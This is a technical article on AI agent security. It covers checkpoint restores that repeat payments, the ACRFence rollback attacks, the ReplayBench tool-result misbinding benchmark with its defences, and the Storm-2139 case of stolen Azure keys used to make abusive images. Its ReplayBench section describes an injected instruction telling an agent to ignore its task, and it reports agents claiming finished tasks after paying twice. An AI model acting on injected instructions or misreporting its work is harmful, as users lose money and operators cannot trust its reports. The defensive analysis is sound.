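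Imported conversations carry more risk, because the customer could have written every word. Putting them in a user message at least stops the service from presenting them as its own model's answers. For the rest of that conversation, the operator can also turn off tools that spend money or reveal private data. A customer could then import a trip plan from another assistant and keep working on it, but would need a new conversation to pay for the trip.

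Before refusing any requests, an operator can run the check for a week or two, only logging failures, and fix the legitimate uses that fail most often. Anthropic's API supports something similar by listing the thinking blocks it dropped from each request. When the operator replaces the secret key, it should keep accepting tags made with the old key until the last of them expires, because deleting the old key immediately would make every open conversation fail the check.

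## Agent sessions restored from a saved checkpoint

An agent's saved session contains the chat history and work in progress, such as a payment that the user has approved but the agent has not yet made. If software restores that session after the payment has gone through, the agent may pay again. A signature on the session would not prevent this, because nobody has altered the session.

### Why agents save their state

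Some agent tasks last for days. Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* gives the example of an invoice dispute, in which the agent stops until the supplier replies and then continues. A crash during the wait could lose all the work so far, so the agent's software saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can load later.

Checkpoints also let a person approve an action during a task. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the company's toolkit for building agents can pause a run when a tool needs approval, and the developer can store the run and resume it after the decision.

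The contents of a checkpoint depend on the framework, the software library that runs the agent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems in *Safe to Resume?*. LangGraph and CrewAI save messages, intermediate results and the remaining steps. Coding agents such as Cline save the project's files, while E2B saves a whole virtual computer, including its running programs. A checkpoint can also hold permissions. If a user chooses to always approve a tool, that decision stays in the saved run and still applies after the run resumes, according to *Human in the loop*, a copy of OpenAI's guide.

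### An invoice paid twice

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point but leaves bank accounts, mailboxes and other companies' databases as they are now. For example, if a user approves a $1,200 invoice and the agent crashes just after paying it, restoring a checkpoint from before the payment does not return the money to the user's account.

| Event | Latest checkpoint | Bank's record |
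|---|---|---|
| User approves the invoice, and the software saves a checkpoint | Approved, not paid | No payment |
| Agent pays the invoice | Approved, not paid | $1,200 paid |
| Agent crashes before the software saves again | Approved, not paid | $1,200 paid |
| Software restores the agent, which makes the pending payment | Approved, not paid | $2,400 paid |

An attacker can cause the crash that leads an agent to restore from a checkpoint. In a demonstration by Wu and colleagues, a LangGraph agent submitted a payment and fetched the receipt in a single step. The attacker controlled the receipt service and returned an error after the payment had gone through. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when a step finishes, so recovery repeated the whole step and sent a second payment under the same approval.

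Recording the payment before sending it creates the opposite problem, because a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues built each of 96 workflows in both orders and interrupted it between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

Those figures come from tests that forced the interruption every time, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in normal use. In a broader test of 1,735 agent runs, recovery lost track of an outside effect only 2.3% of the time, but few of the tasks used outside services.

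### When an idempotency key fails

Idempotency keys are a standard way for payment services to handle repeated requests. The caller labels each intended payment with a key, and the service pays at most once per key. The key works like a nonce, except that a repeated request gets the original result instead of a refusal.

This protection works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. If the model generates the key when it pays, the key is newer than the checkpoint, so the restore erases it. The restored model then generates a different key, and the bank treats the second request as a new payment.

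Computing the key from the contents of the request can fail too. Suppose the software hashes the payee, the amount and the description, and the model describes the payment as "Invoice 4471" the first time and "Payment for invoice 4471" after the restore. The hashes differ, although both requests are to pay the same bill.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes computing the key only from fields the tool's developer selects. A call that repeats a key within 24 hours, the default period, gets the saved result. The invoice number would be a good field to select. If the developer selected only the payee and amount, and a company owed the same supplier $1,200 twice in one day, the service would wrongly skip the second payment. An agent restored after three days could pay again regardless of the fields selected, because the 24-hour period would have passed.

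*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how well agents use idempotency keys in simulated services. In one test, a request timed out but took effect later. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first request had no key, 68% produced a duplicate, and so did both retries where the agent had changed the key. These agents still had their conversation and could copy the key from it, but an agent restored to a point before the request cannot.

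The operator's software should therefore create the key when the user approves the payment, save it in the checkpoint and attach it to every attempt, so that the model cannot lose or change it. The payment company Stripe, whose rules Li's simulated billing service copied, rejects a repeated key if the other details have changed, so a reworded description would cause an error instead of a second payment.

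If a service doesn't accept keys, the restored agent can look for an existing payment before sending another. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked after a timeout. They duplicated 0.5% of actions when the original request had taken effect and only the reply was missing. When the service was still processing the request, the check found nothing, and the duplicate rate was 56%. Waiting two minutes before checking almost eliminated duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds, but an operator can rely on this only if the service has a known maximum delay.

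Operators also need to check the payment records themselves, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

### The ACRFence experiments

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that exploit a restored agent in this way "semantic rollback attacks" and defines two of them.

In Action Replay, an outsider controls a service the agent uses and makes the agent crash after a payment. The framework restores the agent, which pays again with a new reference number. Each further crash can add another payment.

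Authority Resurrection needs an insider who can rewind the agent. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it still held the unused token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The attack works if the server checks only that the token is genuine.

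The researchers tested both attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using its built-in checkpoints and Qwen3-32B as the model. They simulated the outside services, including a bank that detected duplicate transfers by their reference numbers, and placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action.

| Test | Attacks or runs that succeeded in repeating the action |
|---|---|
| Transfer, with a restore | 10 of 10 |
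| Transfer, without a checkpoint | 0 of 10 |
| Token reuse, server checks only the signature | 2 of 2 |
| Token reuse, server records used tokens | None |

The comparison is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicate transfers, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 75%, all ten trials would still succeed about 6% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents inevitably produce different requests after a restore. They cite research showing that hardware rounding differences can change a model's output even when sampling is turned off. But their transfer test provides little evidence about rewording, because the agent generated a random reference number for each transfer. An ordinary program that generated a random number after the checkpoint would also have paid twice. They didn't test a key that software created and saved in the checkpoint. Such a key should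 have prevented the duplicate transfers.

The proposed defence, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and looks at those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the tool. If the meaning has changed, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. If the call would reuse a spent credential, it warns the agent beforehand.

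The researchers did not build or test this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it. A user who wants to place the same order twice after a restore might also get the old receipt back. ACRFence could also crash after a payment but before logging it, so it would have to log each call in advance and ask the bank about any call without a recorded result. For single-use tokens, a record on the approval server is simpler and worked in the experiment.

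### What the frameworks document

Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems for all 12 agent frameworks they looked at. They concluded that none guarantees an action happens exactly once. The reports don't show how common these problems are, but the frameworks' own documentation also leaves much of the work of preventing them to developers.

*Durable execution*, a page in LangChain's LangGraph documentation, warns that a resumed workflow restarts from the beginning of the interrupted step, not from the line of code where it stopped. LangChain tells developers to put each outside action in its own "task" so that LangGraph can reuse the saved result. A task that started but didn't finish will run again, so the page also recommends using idempotency keys or checking for existing results.

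Google says in its Agent Development Kit documentation that tools may run more than once when a workflow resumes, and that developers should add a duplicate check to tools that make purchases. Developers can also run these agents on Temporal, a system for recoverable workflows. Temporal's *Google ADK integration* describes how Temporal runs each model call and tool call as a separate step so that it can replay the workflow. If a crash occurred after an outside action but before the system recorded it, the result would still be uncertain.

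Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared several frameworks' documentation with their behaviour.

| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed steps don't run again | True after a pause for approval, but completed work ran again after a crash |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, restored from a checkpoint | Completed work doesn't run again | Completed work ran again |
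| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for a person | Earlier code in the step runs again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | As documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | Refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

The CrewAI failure would be hard to notice. After the restore, CrewAI rebuilt the workflow's counter from the start, so its final value was correct. Only a separate log showed that the outside action had happened twice.

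Khan also had up to 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. With 16 processes, one approval triggered the action 16 times in every trial. Two servers could cause a duplicate by accident if both picked up the same approval. Khan prevented the duplicates by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before running the step. Khan works alone and has not yet released the test code, so others cannot easily check the results. However, the tests do not involve a language model, so differences in a model's wording cannot explain the results.

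### Protecting the stored session

*Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* (Figueroa and Eddings, 2026) shows that a coding agent trusts an altered session file. The two researchers, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, recommend signing session files so that software can detect changes.

An operator can protect a checkpoint with the same kind of tag that protects a chat history. The tag should cover the whole checkpoint, including pending tool calls and permissions, and tie it to one account and task. If the session and the secret key are both on the user's computer, the user can probably alter the file and compute a valid new tag. A session that carries a company's permissions should therefore be stored on a server where the user's account can't write to it directly. The agent's file tools should not have access to that storage either, or an attacker could get the agent to edit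 its own session.

A tag doesn't show that the restored parts belong together. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent called Hermes, which removed malware from a software project and then ran a security scan that passed. A rollback restored the infected files but kept the scan result, so the agent released the malware as verified. Both the files and the scan result were genuine. An operator can prevent this by storing a hash of the scanned files with the result and comparing it with a hash of the current files before release.

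Similar mismatches occurred in 67% of the 1,735 runs in their broader test. In each of these runs, part of the agent's state that the checkpoint didn't cover came back in a different version, and the difference could have affected the task. The 67% includes ordinary failures as well as security problems.

The operator needs to check the user's permissions again when a session resumes, because the user may have changed jobs or lost access while the agent was paused. This check takes little effort, but the operator also has to decide which saved approvals are still valid. One option is to ask the user again about payments and deletions after a long pause. Current permissions also don't show whether the agent has already used an approval, so the operator needs to record each use in a database that isn't rolled back when the agent is restored.

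The target of an action can also change during a pause. In another attack by Wu and colleagues, an agent had permission to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox was selected, and by the time the user restored the task, the real mailbox was selected. The restored agent set up forwarding there. Naming the mailbox in every command would have prevented this mistake.

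## Genuine tool results delivered to the wrong task: the ReplayBench experiments

An agent can also act on the wrong evidence without any rollback. A tool can return a true result that the operator's software then delivers, unaltered, to the wrong task. Zhi and colleagues call this tool-result misbinding and built a benchmark, ReplayBench, to measure how often it leads an agent to do the wrong thing.

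### Order 1837 and order 2941

In the paper's example, one task checks the status of order 1837 at an online shop, and another has to cancel order 2941. The software gives the second task the status result for order 1837, and the agent cancels order 1837. One customer loses an order they wanted, and order 2941 still ships unless somebody notices.

A signature would not prevent this, because the result has integrity. What it lacks is binding to the task that receives it.

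Zhi and colleagues express binding as a function. When a tool *f* runs with arguments $x_s$, it produces the result $r_s = f(x_s)$ in a context $C_s$. The context includes the task, the state of the outside world and the point the task has reached, because all of these affect whether the agent can still safely use the result. The function

$$\mathcal{B}(r, C) \in \{0, 1\}$$

equals 1 if result *r* is correctly bound to context *C*, and 0 if it isn't. In normal use, $\mathcal{B}(r_s, C_s) = 1$. Misbinding means that an agent uses the result in another context $C_t$, where $\mathcal{B}(r_s, C_t) = 0$.

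In the example, $r_s$ is the status of order 1837, $C_s$ is the task in which the agent requested it, and $C_t$ is the cancellation of order 2941. A context can also change while the task stays the same. If order 2941 ships just after the agent has checked it, the result "not yet shipped" no longer fits the context, although it is about the right order. The function defines the failure but doesn't give software a way to detect it. A working defence has to compare something simpler, such as an identifier or a counter.

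### How the benchmark works

ReplayBench has 19 scenarios, ranging from email attachments and bank payments to prescriptions and smart-home devices. Its simulated tools keep records that a program can inspect afterwards. In each replay trial, a source task runs normally and gets a genuine tool result. The benchmark stores it and later delivers it to a target task, at the point where the agent expects a tool's answer.

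The benchmark covers four types of failure.

| Failure type | Problem with the replayed result | Illustration with the shop's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | It belongs to another task, about another object | The status of order 1837 arrives in the task to cancel order 2941 |
| Stale context | It was valid, but the situation has changed | "Order 2941 can be cancelled" arrives after the courier has collected the parcel |
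| Duplicate effect | The agent has already acted on it | "Refund approved for order 2941" arrives again after the agent has paid the refund |
| Wrong order of events | It arrives after a later event has overtaken it | "Order 2941 is ready to send" arrives after the customer has cancelled |

The result can reach the target task when recovery software reads it from a database, a worker takes it from a queue of undelivered results, or a resumed session loads it from a cache. Zhi and colleagues built simple versions of all three routes and don't claim that any particular framework delivers results to the wrong task in these ways. The route made little difference. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, the wrong-object replay caused errors in 70% to 100% of trials by every route.

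To track how far each failure gets, the benchmark checks whether the misdelivered result reached the agent, whether the agent requested a wrong action, whether the software that carries out actions accepted the request, and whether the simulated records ended up wrong. A separate program reads the records after each run to determine the final-state error rate, which is the share of trials that end with wrong records. The earlier checks help compare defences, because one defence may hide the result from the agent while another lets it through and blocks the action.

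### Eight models, one kind of mistake

The main experiment tested the wrong-object replay on eight models, three agent frameworks and seven of the scenarios, giving 168 combinations, normally with ten trials each. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 combinations every trial ended in an error.

| Model | Mean final-state error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 | 0.933 to 0.995 |
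| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 | 0.838 to 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 | 0.790 to 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 | 0.738 to 0.924 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 | 0.643 to 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.486 to 0.733 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 | 0.124 to 0.324 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.048 |

Claude Opus 5's rate corresponds to about four errors in 210 trials, all of them in the security scenario.

The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation between combinations, the scenario for 6%, and the framework for less than 1%. The framework averages ranged from 0.607 for LlamaIndex to 0.686 for LangGraph, with OpenAI's Agents SDK in between. Changing frameworks is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although it can matter a lot in a single case. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash never made the email mistake in LlamaIndex but always made it in OpenAI's SDK.

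The wording of the task probably raised the error rates. In one email case that Zhi and colleagues present in detail, the user asks the agent to verify attachment B and act on the verified attachment, but adds that if the verification is still in progress, the agent may act on an approved object that is already visible. The replayed result shows attachment A as approved. An agent that sends attachment A is doing something the user allowed, but the benchmark counts this as an error because the task was about attachment B.

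A customer who wants to cancel order 2941 would rarely add that another approved order will do. If the other scenarios are worded similarly, the 0.649 error rate is for agents that were allowed to take a shortcut, and agents with plainer instructions might make fewer errors. The wording affects the ranking of the models less because they all worked on the same tasks, but the ranking may partly reflect how literally each model takes that permission.

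### Where the 0.989 comes from

Zhi and colleagues also report a mean error rate of 0.989 "across the full benchmark". This run covered all 228 combinations of 19 scenarios, four failure types and three routes, with ten trials each. It tested only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, not Claude Opus 5, so the figure doesn't describe agents in general.

This figure is higher than 0.649 for several reasons. GPT-5.5 was already one of the more vulnerable models. It sometimes avoided the wrong-object mistake, but only in the email, file sharing and security scenarios, which were all among the seven in the main experiment. Adding the other twelve scenarios raised its wrong-object average to 0.954. The other three failure types caused an error in every trial, and they make up three quarters of the 228 settings.

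Those three types were also hard for the other models. In a separate test on file sharing, Zhi and colleagues ran each type on all eight models in all three frameworks. Of the 72 combinations, 64 produced an error in every trial. Qwen3.8-Max avoided every wrong-object error in file sharing in the main experiment, but failed every trial of the other three types. Most of the exceptions appear to come from Claude Opus 5, but the totals imply that it also failed every trial in at least two of its nine combinations.

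In a wrong-object replay, a careful model can detect that the result is about a different file from the one it requested. In the other three types, the file is the right one, and the only problem is that something has happened since the tool produced the result. Unless the conversation mentions that event, the model may have no way to detect the problem. A 100% error rate is then better evidence that the operator is relying on the model for a check that belongs in software than that the model is badly trained.

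### Dates, warnings and unrelated tasks

Zhi and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex made fewer errors in the file-sharing scenario when it could see fields showing the age of the replayed result and the version of the data it came from. For very old results, showing these fields lowered the error rate from 1.0 to 0.60. For newer results, the fields made no difference.

An explicit warning that the earlier authorisation had been revoked worked better, reducing the error rate from 1.0 to 0.20. Changing the state of the resource without such a warning had no effect. The warning was still unreliable, and in one printed run the agent shared the wrong file without mentioning the revocation.

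The evidence that visible age fields reduce errors is weak, because each setting had only ten trials. Four of the 20 trials with very old results ended without an error, and all four were in the group with visible fields. If the fields had no effect, all four would fall in that group by chance about 4% of the time. The error rate also varied between experiments with almost the same set-up. For wrong-object replays in file sharing, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 0.70 in the main experiment, 0.87 when Zhi and colleagues extended it to 30 trials, and 1.0 in the baseline for the age test. The rate of 0.60 with visible fields is not far below that range. The effect of the revocation warning is much harder to attribute to chance.

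The agent sometimes rejected results from unrelated tasks. In the email scenario, a result from a calendar check reached the agent every time but caused no errors. In the file-sharing scenario, a result from a payee check caused an error every time. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will notice a misplaced result just because it comes from another part of the business. Similarity between the names of the two objects made no clear difference in either scenario.

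### Why resistance to injected instructions didn't carry over

To compare replay with indirect prompt injection, Zhi and colleagues took the same genuine result and added a field telling the agent to ignore its task and act on the wrong object. The table gives the final-state error rates for the models with valid results in both conditions.

| Model | Email, replay | Email, injection | Files, replay | Files, injection |
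|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a malicious instruction made DeepSeek and GLM safer, even though the injected version also contained the whole misplaced approval. In the printed DeepSeek run, the model identified and rejected the instruction, then tried to verify the right attachment again. The model seems to have taken the instruction as a sign that something was wrong with the result. The plain replay contained no instruction, and every field was what the tool normally returns, so training a model to spot instructions hidden in data would not help it here.

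The injected instruction was also about as blatant as possible, so the zeros are weak evidence of resistance to subtler attacks. A study covered by The Hacker News in July 2026 tested one such attack, called agent data injection. The attacker plants false facts instead of commands, for example by hiding a fake record of a check in a proposed code change so that the agent treats the check as already run. Defences built for agents blocked almost all ordinary injected commands, but attacks using planted facts still succeeded up to 50% of the time.

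The attacks in ReplayBench use genuine tool results rather than planted false facts, so the two kinds of attack need different defenses. Checking which call produced a result would not catch a false record in a web page, because the page is the genuine response to the agent's current call.

### Three checks, worked on the order example

Zhi and colleagues put their three defences in the tool gateway, the software between the agent and its tools, and none relies on the model to detect a replay.

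**Call-ID binding** gives each tool call its own identifier and labels the result with it. Suppose the status check on order 1837 was call 5512, and the agent that has to cancel order 2941 is waiting for the result of call 5590. When the stored result arrives labeled 5512, the gateway withholds it, so the agent never reads about order 1837 and has no reason to cancel it.

**One-use tickets** take effect later, when the agent tries to change something. The gateway attaches a ticket to each result, and the agent must present an unused ticket from its own session for every such action. If a replayed status for order 1837 leads the agent to ask to cancel that order, the gateway refuses because the ticket came from another session or has already been used.

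Zhi and colleagues describe the ticket as belonging to a session but not to a particular object. A confused agent might therefore present a valid ticket from its own check of order 2941 with a request to cancel order 1837. An operator can prevent this by writing the order number into the ticket and having the gateway compare it with the one in the request.

**World-state epochs** use a counter for each object. Order 2941 might be at epoch 7 when the agent checks it, and the result includes that number. If the order then ships, the system raises the counter to 8. If the agent later asks to cancel the order based on the epoch 7 result, the gateway refuses.

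A plain counter would not catch the original mistake, though. If order 1837 has not changed since its status check, the number on the result still matches, and the gateway would cancel the order. Epochs did stop wrong-object replays in the tests. In the sample result that Zhi and colleagues print, the epoch label ends in "A", the letter of both the source task and its attachment, so their check may have compared the task or object as well as the version. An operator who copies the idea should make sure that their own check does so.

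| Defence | Misplaced result reaches the agent | Agent requests the wrong action | Gateway carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | In 70% to 80% of trials | Every time |
| Call-ID binding | No | No | No |
| One-use ticket | Yes | In 90% to 100% of trials | No |
| World-state epoch | Yes | In 80% to 100% of trials | No |

These are the wrong-object results for email and file sharing. The last two defences stopped the action but left the agent just as mistaken as before. If the agent tells the customer "your order is cancelled" before trying to cancel it, the customer still gets false information. The agent has also read data from another task, which could be a privacy problem if that task belonged to someone else.

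### Why matching order numbers isn't enough

The simplest check compares the object in the result with the object of the current task. It would catch the original example, where the two objects, 1837 and 2941, differ. In Zhi and colleagues' test, this check blocked the wrong-object replay and then allowed the legitimate action.

It fails on duplicates. Suppose the agent has paid an approved refund of $40 on order 2941, and the approval arrives a second time. The order number in the result matches the task, and so does the number in the request, so the gateway pays another $40. In the equivalent file-sharing test, the check let the duplicate action through in every trial. It failed in the same way on stale results and results in the wrong order. (The recorded error rate for those two types is zero, but only because the researchers reset the records before the final reading, as they point out.)

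The other defences catch the second refund for different reasons. The approval carries an old call's identifier, its ticket has already been used, and paying the first refund raised the order's epoch.

Call-ID binding only establishes that a result answers the current call. If order 2941 ships between the agent's check and its request to cancel, the result has the correct call ID but is out of date. An epoch counter catches this, provided that the system compares the counter and cancels the order in one database operation.

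The agent may also reuse an old result that is still in its chat history. A check on delivery can't prevent this because no result is being delivered. In *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, a post on LangChain's forum, juancarlos_la reported that an agent with saved history was answering new questions with earlier tool results when it should have called the tool again. The model was a 2024 version of Claude 3 Sonnet, and newer models may do this less. Tickets and epochs would still apply if the agent tried to change something based on the old result, but neither would correct a wrong answer to a question.

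### How far the defence results go

All three defences reduced the final-state error rate to zero in every setting tested, with no false refusals. Zhi and colleagues tested them with only one model and framework, again GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. The file-sharing tests covered all four failure types, but the email tests covered only the wrong-object type.

The narrow test matters less for blocking, because the gateway compares identifiers in ordinary code and so should refuse the same request whichever model sends it. Models are more likely to differ in how they react to a refusal. One may run a fresh check, while another may repeat the request or look for a different tool that does the same thing.

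The claim that the defences don't interfere with legitimate actions needs stronger evidence. After each blocked replay, the researchers turned the replay off, made sure that one legitimate action was possible, and let the agent try it. With about 50 such trials per defence, a defence that wrongly refused 5% of legitimate actions would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. The researchers also left out trials in which this second phase did not finish, so a defence that caused some trials to stall would score better than it should.

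The test doesn't cover deliberate reuse either. Operators often cache a slow tool's answer so that several tasks can share it, and strict call-ID binding would withhold that answer from every task except the one that made the call. The gateway could instead give each task its own record of the cached answer, with a fresh identifier and an age limit. Epochs have a different drawback: every system that can change an order has to update the counter, including the warehouse's software and the screen that support staff use. If one of them doesn't, the gateway will accept stale results without warning.

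### A flaw that sent true results to the wrong client

ReplayBench deliberately delivers a misplaced result in nearly every trial. Its error rates therefore apply once something has gone wrong in the operator's software, and don't measure how often that happens. Zhi and colleagues assume that an attacker or a fault can misdirect results without changing them, and cite two incidents from 2026 as evidence that this is realistic.

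CVE-2026-25536 is a flaw in the official TypeScript software development kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. According to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the kit's clients number their requests from 0, so two clients soon use the same numbers. This did no harm as long as the server kept a separate connection object for each client, but if the operator reused one object for all clients, a second request with the same number overwrote the server's record of which client was waiting.

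| Event | Client listed as waiting for reply 4 |
|---|---|
| First agent sends request 4, about order 1837 | First agent |
| Second agent sends its own request 4, about order 2941 | Second agent |
| The result for order 1837 is ready | Second agent, so it receives the result |

The result is genuine and unaltered, and its number matches the second agent's pending call, so a call-ID check that relied on these numbers would have accepted it. Identifiers used for binding therefore have to be unique across all clients. Long random values are one option.

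The fault needed at least two clients with overlapping requests, and the advisory calls it most common in stateless deployments. A related fault occurred when several connections shared one server object. Version 1.26.0 of the kit stops with an error in these situations instead of misdirecting the message. The flaw also reached operators through other software. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warned in April that older versions of the mcp-handler package still accepted faulty versions of the kit.

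OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10. It rates the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity as low, which is reasonable if the main danger is that one customer sees another's data. The ReplayBench experiments give reason to expect greater harm when the recipient is an agent that can cancel orders or send money.

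The flaw supports only part of the threat model. It shows that ordinary software can deliver a true result to the wrong agent, but the advisory describes no case of an agent acting on one. The misdirected reply was also new, not a stored one sent again. An attacker with an ordinary account would have found it easier to receive other people's data than to send a chosen result to a chosen victim, because targeting a victim depends on the timing and numbering of the victim's requests.

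The other incident is closer to ReplayBench. In March 2026, a user of LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, reported that one shared agent object was serving several conversations at once and mixing up their saved data. According to Zhi and colleagues' summary of the report, this happened in production and affected later tool calls. It is a single report and involves no attacker.

Users of other frameworks have described similar faults. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a post on LangChain's forum, traces a leak in the Python version of LangGraph to a list that simultaneous runs can share. On Agno's forum, arun477 reported in *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants* that agents with separate session identifiers often ended up with the same session state, although their chat histories stayed separate.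 In January 2026, Agno announced in *Per-request isolation delivers safer concurrency and simpler multi-tenant operations* that each request would run on a fresh copy of the agent.

These reports are stronger evidence for accidental misdelivery than for deliberate attacks. A deliberate attacker would need a similar bug or access to the operator's queue or cache, and Zhi and colleagues cite no public case of such an attack.

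Even a rare fault can matter at scale. Suppose an operator's agents receive a million tool results a day, the software misdirects one in 100,000, and every misdirected result reaches a task that can change something. Those ten results would cause six or seven wrong actions a day at ReplayBench's average rate, or about one every five days at Claude Opus 5's rate for wrong-object replays. The benchmark's permissive task wording probably makes both estimates too high, though stale or duplicate results could make the Claude Opus 5 estimate too low. The operator can measure how often its software misdirects results by running call-ID binding in a mode that only logs mismatches, before letting it block anything.

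## Stolen keys and reused approvals: the Storm-2139 case

A request to a model or a tool usually carries a credential as well as a chat history. Someone who copies the credential can send their own requests, and the service will treat them as the owner's. In 2024 Microsoft found people doing this with credentials stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models for businesses. Microsoft calls the network behind it Storm-2139.

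### What Microsoft alleges

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) dates the discovery to late July 2024, when the company noticed prohibited images being made with customers' API keys. Microsoft concluded that the group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group had written two pieces of software, a simple form for requesting images and a relay that sent the requests to Microsoft using the stolen keys. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

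The group also sold access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them at different prices, and users who made the images.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) and CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the papers in January 2025. On 27 February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The amended complaint also lists seven unnamed users. Microsoft says four of them made abusive images, but it found no content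 from the other three that broke its terms.

These are one side's allegations in a civil case. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals, but its latest account, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions only the seizure of the group's domains. The undated page, whose newest entry is from June 2026, reports arrests or prison sentences in two other cases, so it would probably have mentioned any in this one.

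Microsoft said publicly that the keys were "scraped from public sources", but in the complaint it filed the same day, it admitted that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of them. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the size of the operation. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had over 3,500 users, but several of the emails they received came from suspected members trying to blame each other. The complaint puts the loss only at more than $5,000, the minimum the law requires.

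### Why a copied key works

An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, too long to guess. It is a bearer secret, meaning the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Ann's signature covered one payment order, so Eve could only repeat that order. An API key is the same in every request and is not tied to the request's content, so a thief with a copy can request anything the owner could.

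According to the complaint, most Azure services use keys for login by default, although Microsoft advises customers to switch to its identity system for live applications. Customers who kept using keys therefore had weaker protection.

The case also shows that using a packaged attack takes little skill. Someone had to work out how to send requests with the stolen keys, but after that, a buyer only had to fill in a form. People who copy a jailbreak prompt from a website benefit from someone else's work in the same way.

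The Storm-2139 case fits NIST's definition of a replay attack, which is about captured access information. It was not a replay of messages in the strict sense, because the users copied only the key and wrote new requests. A nonce would not have stopped them, just as it would not stop a jailbreak pasted into a new request.

Stolen keys also complicate enforcement because the abuse appears to come from the victim. Azure's abuse monitoring checks for harmful requests, and after confirming a pattern of abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and may suspend their access. The email can alert a customer to the stolen key, but a suspension shuts down an honest business's application.

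### A token that needs a new signature for each request

A sender-constrained token works only for the program that obtained it, because using it also requires a private key that the program never sends. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to do this with OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to a service. If the online shop's server used DPoP to call a model provider, the process would go like this:

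1. The shop's server creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private one.
2. The server asks for an access token and signs the request with its private key. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, ties the new token to the shop's public key.
3. For each request to the model provider, the shop's server signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
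4. The provider checks the proof before it answers.

The proof is a signature over a few facts about the request:

$$\text{proof} = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(\text{method},\ \text{address},\ \text{time},\ \text{identifier},\ H(\text{token}))$$

The method is the type of web request, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it. The address is where the request is sent, the identifier is a long random value that the server uses for only one proof, and *H*(token) is a hash of the access token. The provider checks that the signature is valid, that the method and address match the request, that the proof is recent and that the hash matches the token. It also checks that the key that made the signature is the one tied to the token.

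Suppose a thief copies one complete request, including the token and the proof, but doesn't have the private key.

| What the thief sends | Provider's response |
|---|---|
| The token alone | Refused, because there is no proof |
| The token with a proof signed by the thief's own key | Refused, because the token is tied to another key |
| The copied token and proof, to a different address | Refused, because the address doesn't match |
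| The copied request, an hour later | Refused, because the proof is too old |
| The copied request, a few seconds later | Refused if the provider records identifiers, otherwise accepted |
| The copied token and proof with a different prompt, a few seconds later | Refused if the provider records identifiers, otherwise accepted |

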